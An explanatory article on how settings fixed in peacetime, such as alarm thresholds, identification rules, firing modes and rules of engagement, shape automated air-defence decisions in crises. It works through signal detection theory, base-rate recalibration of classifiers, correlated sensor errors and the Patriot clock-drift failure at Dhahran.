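# Automated military decision loops: how settings fixed in peacetime shape behaviour in a crisis

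## What a military decision loop is and which of its settings are fixed in advance

A military decision loop is the repeated sequence in which an armed force detects something, identifies it, decides what to do and acts. Military writers often call it the OODA loop, for observe, orient, decide and act. Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, traces the idea to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who developed it in the 1970s from fighter combat, where the pilot who completed the sequence faster had the advantage. Computers now carry out much of the sequence in air defences, missile warning systems and targeting software. They follow settings, which are values or rules that people fix in advance to determine how the loop responds to what it detects. A setting may be a number in a program, a written order, a list of places or the position of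 a switch.

Boyd put less weight on speed than his popularisers do. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, stresses that Boyd's scheme centred on orientation, the commander's understanding of the situation. This understanding draws on culture, experience and "unfolding circumstances", and shapes even what the commander notices. In an automated loop, the settings supply much of this orientation. They reflect the experience and expectations of the people who wrote them, and unfolding circumstances affect the loop only through the inputs those people provided for.

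### One radar track, from detection to firing

A surface-to-air missile battery guarding an airfield might detect an object on radar that is flying fast and low towards the runway and does not answer by radio. It could be an attacking aircraft, a cruise missile, or a friendly aircraft returning with a broken radio. *U.S. Army Air and Missile Defense Operations* (U.S. Army, 2020), a field manual, divides the battery's response into a fixed sequence: surveil and detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess. Different settings govern each step.

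Detection depends on a threshold, the strength of evidence at which the system treats an echo as an object. Because radars also pick up clutter and noise, a low threshold produces false alarms, while a high one produces misses. Detection also depends on where the radar is pointed. The radar of Patriot, the US Army's long-range air defence system, covers only a sector, so planners assign each battery a bearing on which to centre its coverage. The Army's 1997 manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* tells planners to point this bearing at suspected launch sites when they expect ballistic missiles, because the system handles a missile more reliably the closer it flies to that line. What the radar detects therefore depends partly on a judgement, made before any launch, about where the enemy will fire from.

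Identification has two parts. The first, classification, establishes what kind of object this is (an aircraft, a cruise missile, a ballistic missile), and software does it largely by comparing the object's behaviour with stored descriptions. The second, identification in the narrow sense, establishes whose it is. For this the battery can use identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio question to which a friendly aircraft returns the right answer. A missing answer is only weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, since the equipment may be faulty or the code out of date, so the crew or the computer needs a rule for interpreting it. In a US-led operation the area air defence commander, usually the head of the air component, issues those procedures. A 1987 U.S. Army manual on Patriot describes an automatic and a manual mode for identification, separate from the modes for firing. A crew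 may therefore decide for itself whether to fire and still rely on the computer to identify the target.

The system next predicts where and when the object will arrive and checks this against the defended asset list, a ranked list of places worth protecting. Planners rank each place by its importance to the operation, its vulnerability and the likelihood of attack. The joint force commander, who commands all the services in the theatre, then sets a level of protection. For ballistic missile defence, the levels run from 0 (no active defence, with the risk accepted) to 4 (a defence that lets almost nothing through). The airfield is presumably high on the list, while a road bridge ten kilometres away may not be on it.

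The rules of engagement and the weapons control status determine whether the battery may fire. The rules of engagement are orders that set when and against what a force may use its weapons. The weapons control status is a shorter instruction, which in US practice is "free", "tight" or "hold". Under "free", a crew may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly; under "tight", only at what it has identified as hostile; and under "hold", only in self-defence or on a direct order. Changing the status from "free" to "tight" therefore forbids a crew from firing at an object that remains unidentified.

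If the battery engages, another setting determines whether it fires one missile and checks the result or fires two almost together. Planners choose the method to meet a statistical goal, such as letting fewer than 10 per cent of attackers through. After firing, the crew or the system assesses the result, and if the object is still flying, the sequence starts again.

### Human in the loop, human on the loop

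Once firing is permitted, the firing mode determines whether an operator must authorise the launch. The clearest account is in *Patriot Wars* by Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on and around Patriot for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, the system does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can abort the missile in flight in either mode, so the modes differ in what happens when the operator does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or lack of time.

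Writers call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) roughly matches these phrases to two official US categories. The Department of Defense defines both in its policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the White House ordered the Pentagon to review in 2026. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further input, but its operator can intervene and end the engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Other autonomous weapons are unsupervised once they are active.

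These categories describe policy at least as much as engineering. The drone maker Anduril markets its Altius, which can carry out a whole mission alone, as having an operator on the loop. Yet Just Security reports that, according to the company's head, the operator still makes the final call on each target. The degree of human involvement is therefore a setting, and often an old one. In a 1997 manual, the U.S. Army instructs Patriot crews to fight ballistic missiles in automatic mode because operators have very little time to decide. A lieutenant who switches to that mode in wartime is following a choice that a doctrine office made years before.

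The phrase "human supervised" therefore conveys less than it seems to. The supervisor of an automatic engagement sees a label, a predicted impact point and the time remaining. All three come from rules that other people wrote, perhaps before the supervisor joined the army. The supervisor can stop the launch but can do little to change the logic behind it. Hawley writes that Patriot's automatic mode gives operators few points at which to influence the engagement, and that a contractor's engineer said its logic came from Safeguard, an anti-missile system of the early 1970s. US policy has for decades required "positive human control" over such systems. According to Hawley, nobody ever defined the term clearly, and developers and users have been content with a "warm body" at the console. This is the view of one disillusioned insider, though few people have watched a single automated weapon for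 as long.

### Who fixes each setting, and who can change it

Settings differ greatly in how old they are and how easy they are to change. The intervals below are rough and follow US practice where practice varies.

| Setting | Who fixes it | How long before use | Who can change it in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm threshold | Engineers and the agency that buys the system | Years, with some later tuning | Technical staff; crews only where the design gives them a control |
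| Identification rule | Engineers for the classification software; the area air defence commander for procedures | Years for software, months for procedures, hours for IFF codes | The area air defence commander; crews can take over identification where a manual mode exists |
| Firing mode | Engineers for what each mode does; manuals and commanders for which one to use | Years for the design, hours or less for the choice | The crew, within its orders |
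| Rules of engagement | National military staffs for standing rules; theatre commanders for additions | Years for standing rules, months or weeks for additions | The issuing commander or a superior |
| Target list or defended asset list | Planning and intelligence staffs propose; a senior commander approves | Months to days | The approving commander or a delegate |
| Casualty limit | Senior commanders, with legal advice | Months to days | The commander who set it or a superior |
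| Trained behaviour of a model | Developers, through training data; developers and users, through written instructions | Months or years for training, months to minutes for instructions | Developers, by retraining; users, by changing the instructions or switching the model off |

The rows are nested. A crew can change the firing mode in seconds, but what each mode does has been the same for years. Casualty limits are similar. The Department of Defense counts any strike whose collateral damage goes beyond the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent as an "unintended engagement", but the directive contains no figure. Any numerical limit is in the orders for a particular operation, which sit within a standing framework that may be much older.

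Rules of engagement can stay in force for years. The Joint Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement* (2005), which sets out the general rules for US forces, is dated 13 June 2005 and carries a note certifying it as current three years later. Age is not in itself a defect, because some rules are meant to be permanent. U.S. Air Force doctrine, for example, treats the right of self-defence as inherent in all rules of engagement, and leaves to special instructions whether a unit may also fire in defence of others. A superior with a strong enough reason can still reverse such a rule by order, as the Air Force did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq when it withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence.

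Software takes longer to change. Under the US directive, engineers must test any change made after a weapon's initial operational trials to confirm that the weapon's critical safety features still work. An autonomous weapon that went through senior review needs a new one if its algorithms, intended targets or intended environment change substantially from what the reviewers approved. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in an urgent case, but this requires a decision far above the level of the battery.

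Authority to fire tends to move down the chain of command under pressure. When an air battle intensifies, the U.S. Army manual allows commanders to pass engagement authority down as far as the leaders of Avenger teams, who operate short-range missiles from a vehicle. Arranging this before the event is called pre-delegation. The decision to fire therefore tends to fall to the people with the least power to change the settings behind it. The same manual states that a commander cannot specify the task and purpose for every contingency, so subordinates are expected to fill the gaps by understanding what the commander wants. A sergeant can do this, but a program can only follow a rule written for the case or a default.

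### Written rules and learned models

The last row of the table differs in kind from the others. Patriot and Aegis, the US Navy's shipborne air defence system, run on hand-written rules of the form "if the object does this, then treat it as that". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, argued in an April 2026 paper that engineers can in principle fully specify how such software behaves. The same input gives the same output, and engineers can trace why. After an accident, they can find the rule responsible and rewrite it.

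A machine-learning model has no such list of rules. Its developers train it on many examples, adjusting its internal values until its outputs are good enough, and the patterns it then follows are not written down in a form a person can read. Developers and users can also steer some models with written instructions, including the language models that militaries have begun to connect to targeting software. These instructions are easy to read and quick to change, but their effect is much harder to predict than that of an if-then rule because it depends on how the trained model responds to them. The model's behaviour still depends on choices made in advance, but inspecting those choices requires looking at which examples the developers collected, what they left out and how they tested the result.

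A model may do poorly on inputs that differ from its training examples. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the case of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do poorly on images of Russia or Germany because the landscape differs. Such a model still labels the unfamiliar images, often with high confidence and without any warning, so the operator may be unable to tell which labels are wrong. An enemy who learns what the model responds to can also feed it misleading inputs.

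Written rules can fail in much the same way as learned models. Hawley calls Patriot's hand-written algorithms "brittle", meaning that they could not cope reliably with unusual or ambiguous situations. Being able to trace a fault in a written rule afterwards is also of limited use to a crew with seconds to act. And learned models can do things that no one has managed to write rules for, such as picking out a concealed vehicle in hours of drone video. But mistakes in written rules are easier to find beforehand, because reviewers can read a rule and ask whether its assumption still holds. With a learned model, they can mostly only test it, and only under the conditions they think of.

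### When a choice made in calm serves in a crisis

All of this leads to one question: when does a choice made in calm serve well in a crisis, and when does it misfire?

There are good reasons to choose settings early. In peacetime, people can consult lawyers, run trials and argue, which they cannot do while a missile is in the air. Some engagements also leave no alternative. Hawley, despite his doubts, accepts that intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for an operator to carry out each step by hand. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to guarantee a human at least five seconds before an autonomous lethal engagement, but it exempts time-critical defences. A system that acts on stored rules can also keep operating after an enemy has cut its communications.

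The objection is that speed and lost communications, the reasons for relying on settings, also prevent anyone from correcting a bad one. According to Johnson, automation generally helps where information is good and the judgement required is precise and fairly predictable, but in a crisis information tends to get worse and judgements less predictable. Raska expects future loops to run at machine speed with limited human oversight, under rules of engagement defined in advance, which would make their behaviour depend more on those rules than before.

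On this reasoning, some settings should go out of date faster than others. A ballistic missile follows much the same path in any war, so a rule based on its trajectory can stay sound for decades. The meaning of an aircraft's failure to answer a radio question depends on who is flying that day, how well their equipment works and whether anyone expects an attack, so a rule about it can be out of date within a week. The same system can use both kinds of rule. If its software mistakes interference for a missile, the system will launch an interceptor at whatever is there, even if its rule for shooting down missiles is sound.

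## How an alarm threshold is chosen, and why it can be wrong when conditions change

The effect of changed conditions is easier to calculate for the alarm threshold than for any other setting in a decision loop. Engineers working on radar and other electronic signals had developed the mathematics, called signal detection theory, by the mid-1950s. Psychologists and doctors then applied it to yes-or-no decisions based on ambiguous evidence. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) lists examples of such decisions, including whether a patient has cancer, whether luggage contains explosives, and "Is that plane intending to attack this ship?"

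### Two overlapping distributions and one threshold

The theory reduces all the evidence about an object to a single score. For a radar track, the score might combine speed, height, heading and the IFF response, with a higher score meaning the object looks more like a missile. A missile at a poor angle to the radar may score low, and a friendly jet in a fast, steep descent may score high. A chart of how often each score occurs for missiles and for friendly aircraft therefore has two overlapping humps. Swets and colleagues give a medical example of this overlap, in which healthy eyes have pressure readings from 0 to 40 and eyes with glaucoma have readings from 10 to 50, so a reading of 25 could come from either.

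The threshold is the score above which the system treats an object as hostile. A hostile object above the threshold is a correct detection, and a harmless one is a false alarm. Below the threshold, a hostile object is a miss and a harmless one is a correct rejection. Lowering the threshold detects more missiles but also flags more harmless aircraft, because the scores of the two groups overlap.

Swets and colleagues give figures for this trade-off in breast cancer screening. If doctors order further tests whenever the estimated probability of cancer reaches 5 per cent, they might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. At a threshold of 2 per cent, they would catch 95 cancers and wrongly alarm 50 women. Moving the threshold cannot improve both figures at once. That requires better evidence, which separates the two groups more clearly. For an air defence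 battery, better evidence means a sharper radar or an IFF system that works. The battery's weapons control status is a similar threshold expressed in words, and changing it from "tight" to "free" lowers the threshold for firing.

### Deriving the best threshold

The best place for the line depends on how common hostile objects are and on what each error costs. Let π be the base rate, the share of all detected objects that really are hostile. Let f₁(x) be the frequency with which hostile objects produce the score x, and f₀(x) the frequency with which harmless ones do. Among all objects with that score, the hostile ones are then in proportion to π × f₁(x) and the harmless ones to (1 − π) × f₀(x). A crew that fires at every such object pays the cost of a false alarm, C_FA, for each harmless one. A crew that holds fire pays the cost of a miss, C_M, for each hostile one. Firing is the cheaper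 policy when

π × f₁(x) × C_M > (1 − π) × f₀(x) × C_FA

or, after rearrangement, when

f₁(x) / f₀(x) > [(1 − π) / π] × [C_FA / C_M]

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often hostile objects produce this evidence than harmless ones do. The right side is the threshold. Swets and colleagues credit the result to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954. Their version also counts the benefits of correct decisions, which is equivalent if each cost is the difference in value between a wrong decision and a correct one.

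An appendix on medical screening from the US National Academies gives an example in which one person in ten has the disease and a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm. The threshold is 9 × 0.1, or 0.9, so evidence that is about evenly balanced is enough to act on. If only one person in a hundred had the disease, with the same test and the same harm from each error, the threshold would be 99 × 0.1, or 9.9, and the evidence would have to favour disease by about ten to one.

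A crisis changes both terms on the right. The base rate can rise from almost zero to something substantial within hours. The balance of harm between a miss and a false alarm can shift either way. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, records that the coalition in Iraq in 2003 worried about chemical warheads, which would make a miss far worse. In a stand-off where neither side has fired, a false alarm is at its most harmful, because shooting down the other side's aircraft could start the war. The crew may not know which warhead is coming or how the other government would react. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes this uncertainty about how much harm an outcome would do from uncertainty about what the object is. A threshold calculation needs an estimate of both.

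A threshold stored in software does not adjust to these changes, and keeping it has the same effect as weighing the two errors differently. Smits (2010) makes this point about medical tests: when a disease becomes more or less common, the old threshold is optimal only for a different ratio of harms. The effect can be extreme in military systems. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of student slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, puts the deaths from a missed missile at possibly thousands and those from downing a friendly aircraft at fewer than ten. With 1,000 and 10 as round figures, and with half of all objects hostile, the threshold is 0.01, which means the crew should fire unless the evidence favours a friendly aircraft by more than a hundred to one. In a campaign with about 4,500 friendly flights for each missile, the same death figures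 give a threshold of about 46. A crew that kept the old 0.01 would be acting as though a missed missile were some 450,000 times as bad as a downed friendly aircraft.

Swets and colleagues call this formula little known and little used. A common alternative is to decide what rate of false alarms is tolerable and then catch as many real targets as that rate allows. Many radars do this automatically, raising the detection threshold where clutter is heavy and lowering it where the background is quiet. This adjusts for changes in the noise, but not for changes in the share of detected objects that are hostile.

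### The same error rate in two situations

According to the Defense Science Board, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days during the 2003 Iraq campaign, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. The Board's public summary does not give the probability that a Patriot unit would label a friendly aircraft as hostile. Suppose it was 1 in 10,000 for each sortie, and that the system missed no missiles. The 41,000 sorties would then produce about four false alarms, alongside nine real ones. Roughly 4 of 13 alarms would be false, even though the system labelled friendly aircraft correctly 99.99 per cent of the time, because friendly sorties far outnumbered missiles.

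If a single raid brought 1,000 missiles while 1,000 friendly flights were in the air, the same error rate would produce an expected 0.1 false alarms and 1,000 real ones. The table shows both cases and what happens if the assumed rate is wrong.

| Situation | Friendly flights | Missiles | Assumed chance of mislabelling a flight | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
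| Iraq 2003 | 41,000 | 9 | 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| Iraq 2003, fewer errors | 41,000 | 9 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |
| Iraq 2003, more errors | 41,000 | 9 | 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| Large raid | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.01% |
| Large raid, more errors | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 1% |

The Defense Science Board reached a similar view without doing this calculation. Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and its crews had learned to trust the software. The Board thought this approach was designed for "heavy missile attacks" and poorly suited to Iraq. The assumed error rate supports that judgement: a crew that rechecked every alarm in the large raid would lose time and almost never find a mistake, whereas in 2003 it would have found one in about a third of alarms.

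The acceptable error rate per observation also depends on how many observations the system will make. The Board points out that with 60 Patriot fire units in the theatre, the possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions, so even a very improbable failure could be expected to happen. If there were two million observations, a 1 in 10,000 risk on each would produce about 200 false alarms. Reducing that to four would require a rate of 1 in 500,000. An error rate measured on a test range is therefore of little use for a campaign without an estimate of how many tracks the campaign will produce.

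The 31 per cent is also an average over a month. The nine missiles arrived on at most nine of the 30 days, so on at least 21 days no missile threatened an area that Patriot was defending, and any alarm was false however good the software was. A crew needs the base rate for its own sector in the present hour, which a planner who sets a threshold months ahead cannot know.

The weakest assumption in the table is that the error rate stays the same when the fighting gets worse. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026), published by the Associated Press, reports that an American aircraft brought down a US F-16 in December 2026 after a series of Iranian drone and missile threats around the Strait of Hormuz. Kuwaiti air defences had shot down three American F-15Es in March, early in the same war. Each case happened when crews had good reason to expect an attack,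 though the cases do not give an error rate because nobody has published the number of flights. If a raid makes errors a hundred times more frequent, as in the last row, false alarms are still only 1 per cent of the total, but there are now ten of them, and each is a friendly aircraft that a battery may fire at.

### When a learned model gives a probability

Many machine-learning classifiers output a probability instead of a raw score. A display that reads "50 per cent hostile" already takes into account the base rate in the data the developers used. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies, so that half of the objects it rates at 50 per cent turn out to be hostile. A model calibrated on one mix of objects is usually miscalibrated on another.

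If only the mix has changed, the correction is simple. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, set it out for any number of classes. With two classes it is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that an object is hostile divided by the probability that it is not:

corrected odds = reported odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

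A model's reported probabilities will be too high if its developers calibrated it where 1 per cent of objects were hostile and the true rate is now 1 in 4,000. The base-rate odds have fallen from 1:99 to 1:3,999, so the odds in each report should be multiplied by 99/3,999, or about 0.025. When the operator sees a report of 50 per cent, which is odds of 1, the corrected probability is about 2.4 per cent, or 1 in 41. A report of 99 per cent should be about 71 per cent, and the model would have to report nearly 98 per cent before the object was more likely hostile than not.

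Even when the probability is right, the decision to fire depends on the harm from a false alarm (C_FA) relative to the harm from a missed missile (C_M). The threshold rule is to fire when the odds exceed C_FA/C_M. With Bertuccelli's rough figures of 10 lives lost to a false alarm and 1,000 to a missed missile, the threshold is about 1 per cent, so a crew should fire at an object with a 2.4 per cent chance of being a missile. If a missed missile would kill only ten people, the crew should wait until the probability exceeds 50 per cent. The case for a low threshold therefore depends largely on an estimate of the harm a missile would do if it got through, and in a crisis that estimate may be worse than the estimate of the base rate.

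There is better evidence from medical imaging than from weapons on what happens when nobody corrects a threshold for a new base rate. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks for 30 diagnostic tasks, then changed the mix of cases from an even balance to ten to one, a much smaller imbalance than the thousands to one of an air campaign. Calibration worsened as the mix moved further from even, and thresholds tuned during development did not carry over. Recalibrating the models with an estimate of the new base rate reduced errors, weighted by their severity, by 25 per cent on average. Of 53 research papers that used the same datasets, only one mentioned recalibration.

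The correction also needs the new base rate, which a battery commander is not given. Saerens and colleagues offer a way to estimate it from unlabelled observations. The program starts with the old base rate, corrects every output, averages the corrected probabilities to get a new base rate, and repeats until the figure settles. They tested it on a network trained on equal numbers of two classes. When the true share of one class in a new batch of 1,000 cases was 10 per cent, the method's estimate averaged 14.7 per cent, and accuracy rose from 90.1 to 93.6 per cent, compared with 94.0 per cent if the true share had been known. That is a good result for a common class, but if only 1 case in 4,000 is a missile, most batches of 1,000 would contain none, and an error of a few percentage points would be more than a hundred times the true rate. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label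 Budgets* (2026) adds that for a miscalibrated model the method is not a consistent estimator, which means that more data need not bring it closer to the truth.

The correction has a more serious limit when new kinds of object appear. It assumes that only the proportions of missiles and aircraft have changed, and that each still looks as it did in the training data. Suppose an enemy introduces a slow, low-flying drone that the developers never saw. The model gives it a 1 per cent chance of being hostile because it resembles a large bird, while a typical airliner gets 2 per cent. The correction multiplies the odds of both by the same factor, so the drone still scores lower than the airliner whatever base rate the operator enters, and any threshold low enough to flag the drone also flags the airliner.

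*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier in the presence of concept drift* tries to relax the assumption by dividing each class into hidden sub-types and letting their proportions change. This could help if an enemy switched from one known missile to another, but the method cannot adjust for a type that was absent from the training data, because it has no proportion for that type. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) shows that a change in the base rate alone does not affect a model's ability to tell the two classes apart, so if that ability changes, something other than the base rate has changed. Measuring that ability directly requires objects whose true identity is known, and there are few of those in the first days of a war.

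### What a second sensor adds

The usual protection against false alarms is to require confirmation from another sensor. If a radar and a satellite each give a false alarm on one night in 1,000, both will do so on the same night only one night in a million. This assumes that their errors are independent, meaning that when there is no attack, a false alarm from one makes a false alarm from the other no more likely.

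Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. They use it for language models that check one another's work, but it holds for any two detectors that answer yes or no. If the error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between the errors is ρ, then

rate of shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)] × √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

Two independent detectors with error rates of 10 and 5 per cent are both wrong 0.5 per cent of the time. If the better detector errs only when the other one does, both are wrong 5 per cent of the time, ten times as often.

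For rare errors, even a slight correlation makes joint false alarms much more common than the product of the two error rates. If the radar and the satellite are each wrong on one night in 1,000, a correlation of 0.01 raises the rate of joint false alarms from 1 to about 11 in a million nights, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 1 in 10,000. At a correlation of 0.01, the sensors would still fail together only about once in 250 years, so no testing programme could find the correlation by counting joint failures. Engineers have to look for common causes of error instead.

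Some common causes lie in the equipment, as when two radars feed the same classification software or an aircraft carries the wrong code for every IFF interrogator it meets. Others are events outside the equipment. The research organisation RAND describes some that could produce genuine-looking signs of a nuclear launch on both satellite and radar, such as the firing of an intercontinental missile that the United States had converted to carry a conventional warhead. Both sensors would correctly detect a large rocket, but people would misinterpret what it was. A third sensor that detects rockets would give the same result, so people would need another kind of evidence, such as advance notice from the country that launched it.

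Learned models can also share causes of error. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists similar training data, overlapping inputs and a shared foundation model, the large general-purpose model that developers adapt for particular tasks. Buying from different suppliers helps less than one would hope. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 language models by reading their judgements from their internal activity. With one reading method, the error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs within a family. Pairs from different families accepted the same false claim 8.9 per cent of the time, against 9.8 per cent within a family, and with another method they did so slightly more often than pairs within a family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the errors of more accurate models coincide more. These experiments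 used text questions, so the figures do not transfer to radar tracks, but they are a reason to measure the correlation before counting a second model as an independent check.

Requiring a second sensor to confirm an attack in effect raises the alarm threshold, so the system misses more real attacks. If each sensor misses 5 per cent of attacks, independently of the other, a rule that requires both to agree misses almost 10 per cent.

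### Thresholds that follow the alert level

If a fixed threshold is wrong whenever the base rate changes, the obvious remedy is to adjust the threshold too. Armed forces do this through alert levels, which let crews act on less evidence when intelligence suggests that an attack is likely. This practice is consistent with the formula. If an attack really has become a hundred times more likely, a commander who keeps the peacetime threshold will hold fire in cases where firing would save lives.

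Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement to Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, describe how the US missile warning system worked, drawing on the work of Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command. By Blair's account, NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. Positive signs from any two of these justified a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis, the intelligence was already positive, so a positive sign from one sensor was enough. NORAD would even have treated the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, since saboteurs might have caused it.

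In peacetime, the imaginary radar and satellite must both signal an attack to raise an alarm, so if their errors are independent, a false alarm occurs on one night in a million. On alert, a signal from either is enough, and false alarms occur on about two nights in 1,000, which is 2,000 times as often. This increase may be acceptable if the alert is justified, but if the alert is a mistake, the system has given up most of its protection against false alarms when nobody is attacking.

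Under the formula, doubt about whether an alert is sound raises the best threshold surprisingly little unless nearly all alerts are mistaken. Suppose that a sound alert means a 1 in 100 chance of attack and a mistaken one leaves the chance at 1 in 100,000. If half of all alerts are mistaken, the overall chance is still about 1 in 200, and the best threshold is only twice what it would be if every alert were sound. If 99 in every 100 are mistaken, the threshold should be about 90 times as high. The small effect of doubt in less extreme cases is the strongest argument for thresholds that move, but it depends on the share of alerts that are sound, and serious alerts are too rare for anyone to know that share.

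The calculation also assumes that the alert and the alarm are independent evidence, which is often untrue. A false alarm can help cause the alert. The alert lowers the threshold, which makes another false alarm more likely, and the staff may read that one as confirmation of the first. Tension can also change what the sensors pick up, because both sides fly more patrols and jam more radars. Barrett and colleagues compare strategic intelligence to a prior probability that analysts combine with the sensor data. The comparison works only if the intelligence is independent of those sensors.

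A partial solution is to set different thresholds for different actions, which Swets and colleagues suggest when several graded responses are available. An alert could lower the threshold for steps a commander can reverse, such as switching on another radar or sending a fighter to look, and leave the threshold for firing unchanged. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) argued in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy* that the choice of response policy for nuclear forces depends partly on how reliable the warning is. But graded responses need time between steps. Bertuccelli puts the flight of Iraq's Al Samoud missile at three to four minutes and Patriot's steps from detection to launch at 50 to 100 seconds. That leaves between one and three minutes for everything else, including the interceptor's flight to its target.

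## The Patriot missile system: rules written for a different war

By Hawley's account, the rules that Patriot follows in automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system built to destroy nuclear warheads at the edge of space in the opening minutes of a nuclear war. Once an operator gave permission to begin, Safeguard's computer ran most of the battle. Hawley considers this design reasonable for that task. There would have been no friendly aircraft at that height to hit by mistake, and a country under nuclear attack would accept a great deal of error to stop one more warhead.

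Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and mistakes about what an object is and which side it belongs to are considerably more likely. Hawley worked on a series of development studies from the late 1970s until January 1984, when the Army first fielded the system. The early studies suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army initially instructed units not to use it. Patriot had the mode because Safeguard's logic was available and because the mode might be needed in some Cold War emergencies.

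The Army changed its mind about automatic mode when it began using Patriot against ballistic missiles. Upgrades from 1988 onwards gave the system a limited ability to intercept them, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because operators had too little time to work through each step. No friendly aircraft were lost, though there were anecdotal reports of near misses. Hawley writes that the Army came home "very full of itself", made automatic mode its normal way of operating, and then used less experienced crews and trained them for less time. His 1992 paper warning against this had no effect.

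The link to Safeguard rests on what one engineer told Hawley, who recalled it decades later. But Hawley's argument doesn't depend on who wrote the code, because it is about where the mode is safe to use. A system that treats an ambiguous object as a missile does far more harm in a crowded sky than in an empty one.

### Dhahran, 25 February 1991

Patriot's deadliest failure in the Gulf War came on 25 February 1991, when a Scud hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit covering that area, never fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, traced the failure to a rounding error in how the computer handled time.

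When Patriot's radar detected an object that looked like a Scud, the software used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The software then processed radar returns only from the range gate, a small region around that point. If the object appeared inside the gate, the system confirmed it as a Scud and could engage it.

Patriot's clock counted time in tenths of a second, as a whole number that began at zero when the crew switched the system on. To use this count in a prediction, the computer had to convert it to seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact form in decimals, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it cut the fraction short. GAO's figures imply an error of about 0.0000000954 seconds in each tenth. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths:

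3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

The gate moves away from the target by a distance equal to the clock error multiplied by the target's speed. The table gives GAO's figures for the clock error and this distance. The last column is extrapolated from Israeli data, which showed a 20 per cent shift after eight hours, assuming the shift grows in proportion to time.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
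|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

Officials in the Army's Patriot Project Office told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent. That happens after about 20 hours of running, and Alpha Battery had been running for about 100. The distances in the table are calculated for a target moving at about 2,000 metres a second. GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, or about 1,680 metres a second. At that speed the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, still far outside the gate.

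The same error would have been harmless in the war engineers designed Patriot to fight. They expected it to face Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour, and to move every few hours to avoid detection. After four hours, the gate for a target at that speed would be off by about nine metres. In Saudi Arabia the targets were more than twice as fast, and the batteries stayed in place to guard airfields and ports. The system's 20-hour limit followed from the length of a register and an assumption about how crews would behave, and no one had chosen or calculated it.

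The Army had two weeks to do so. The Project Office received the Israeli data on 11 February. Officials confirmed the loss of accuracy and wrote a correction, which they released on 16 February. They assumed that no other user ran the system for eight hours or more at a time, and did not work out when it would stop tracking. The gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours, so by simple proportion it would shift by 50 per cent, enough to stop tracking, after 20 hours. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long that was. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so an order to restart it every few hours would have been enough.

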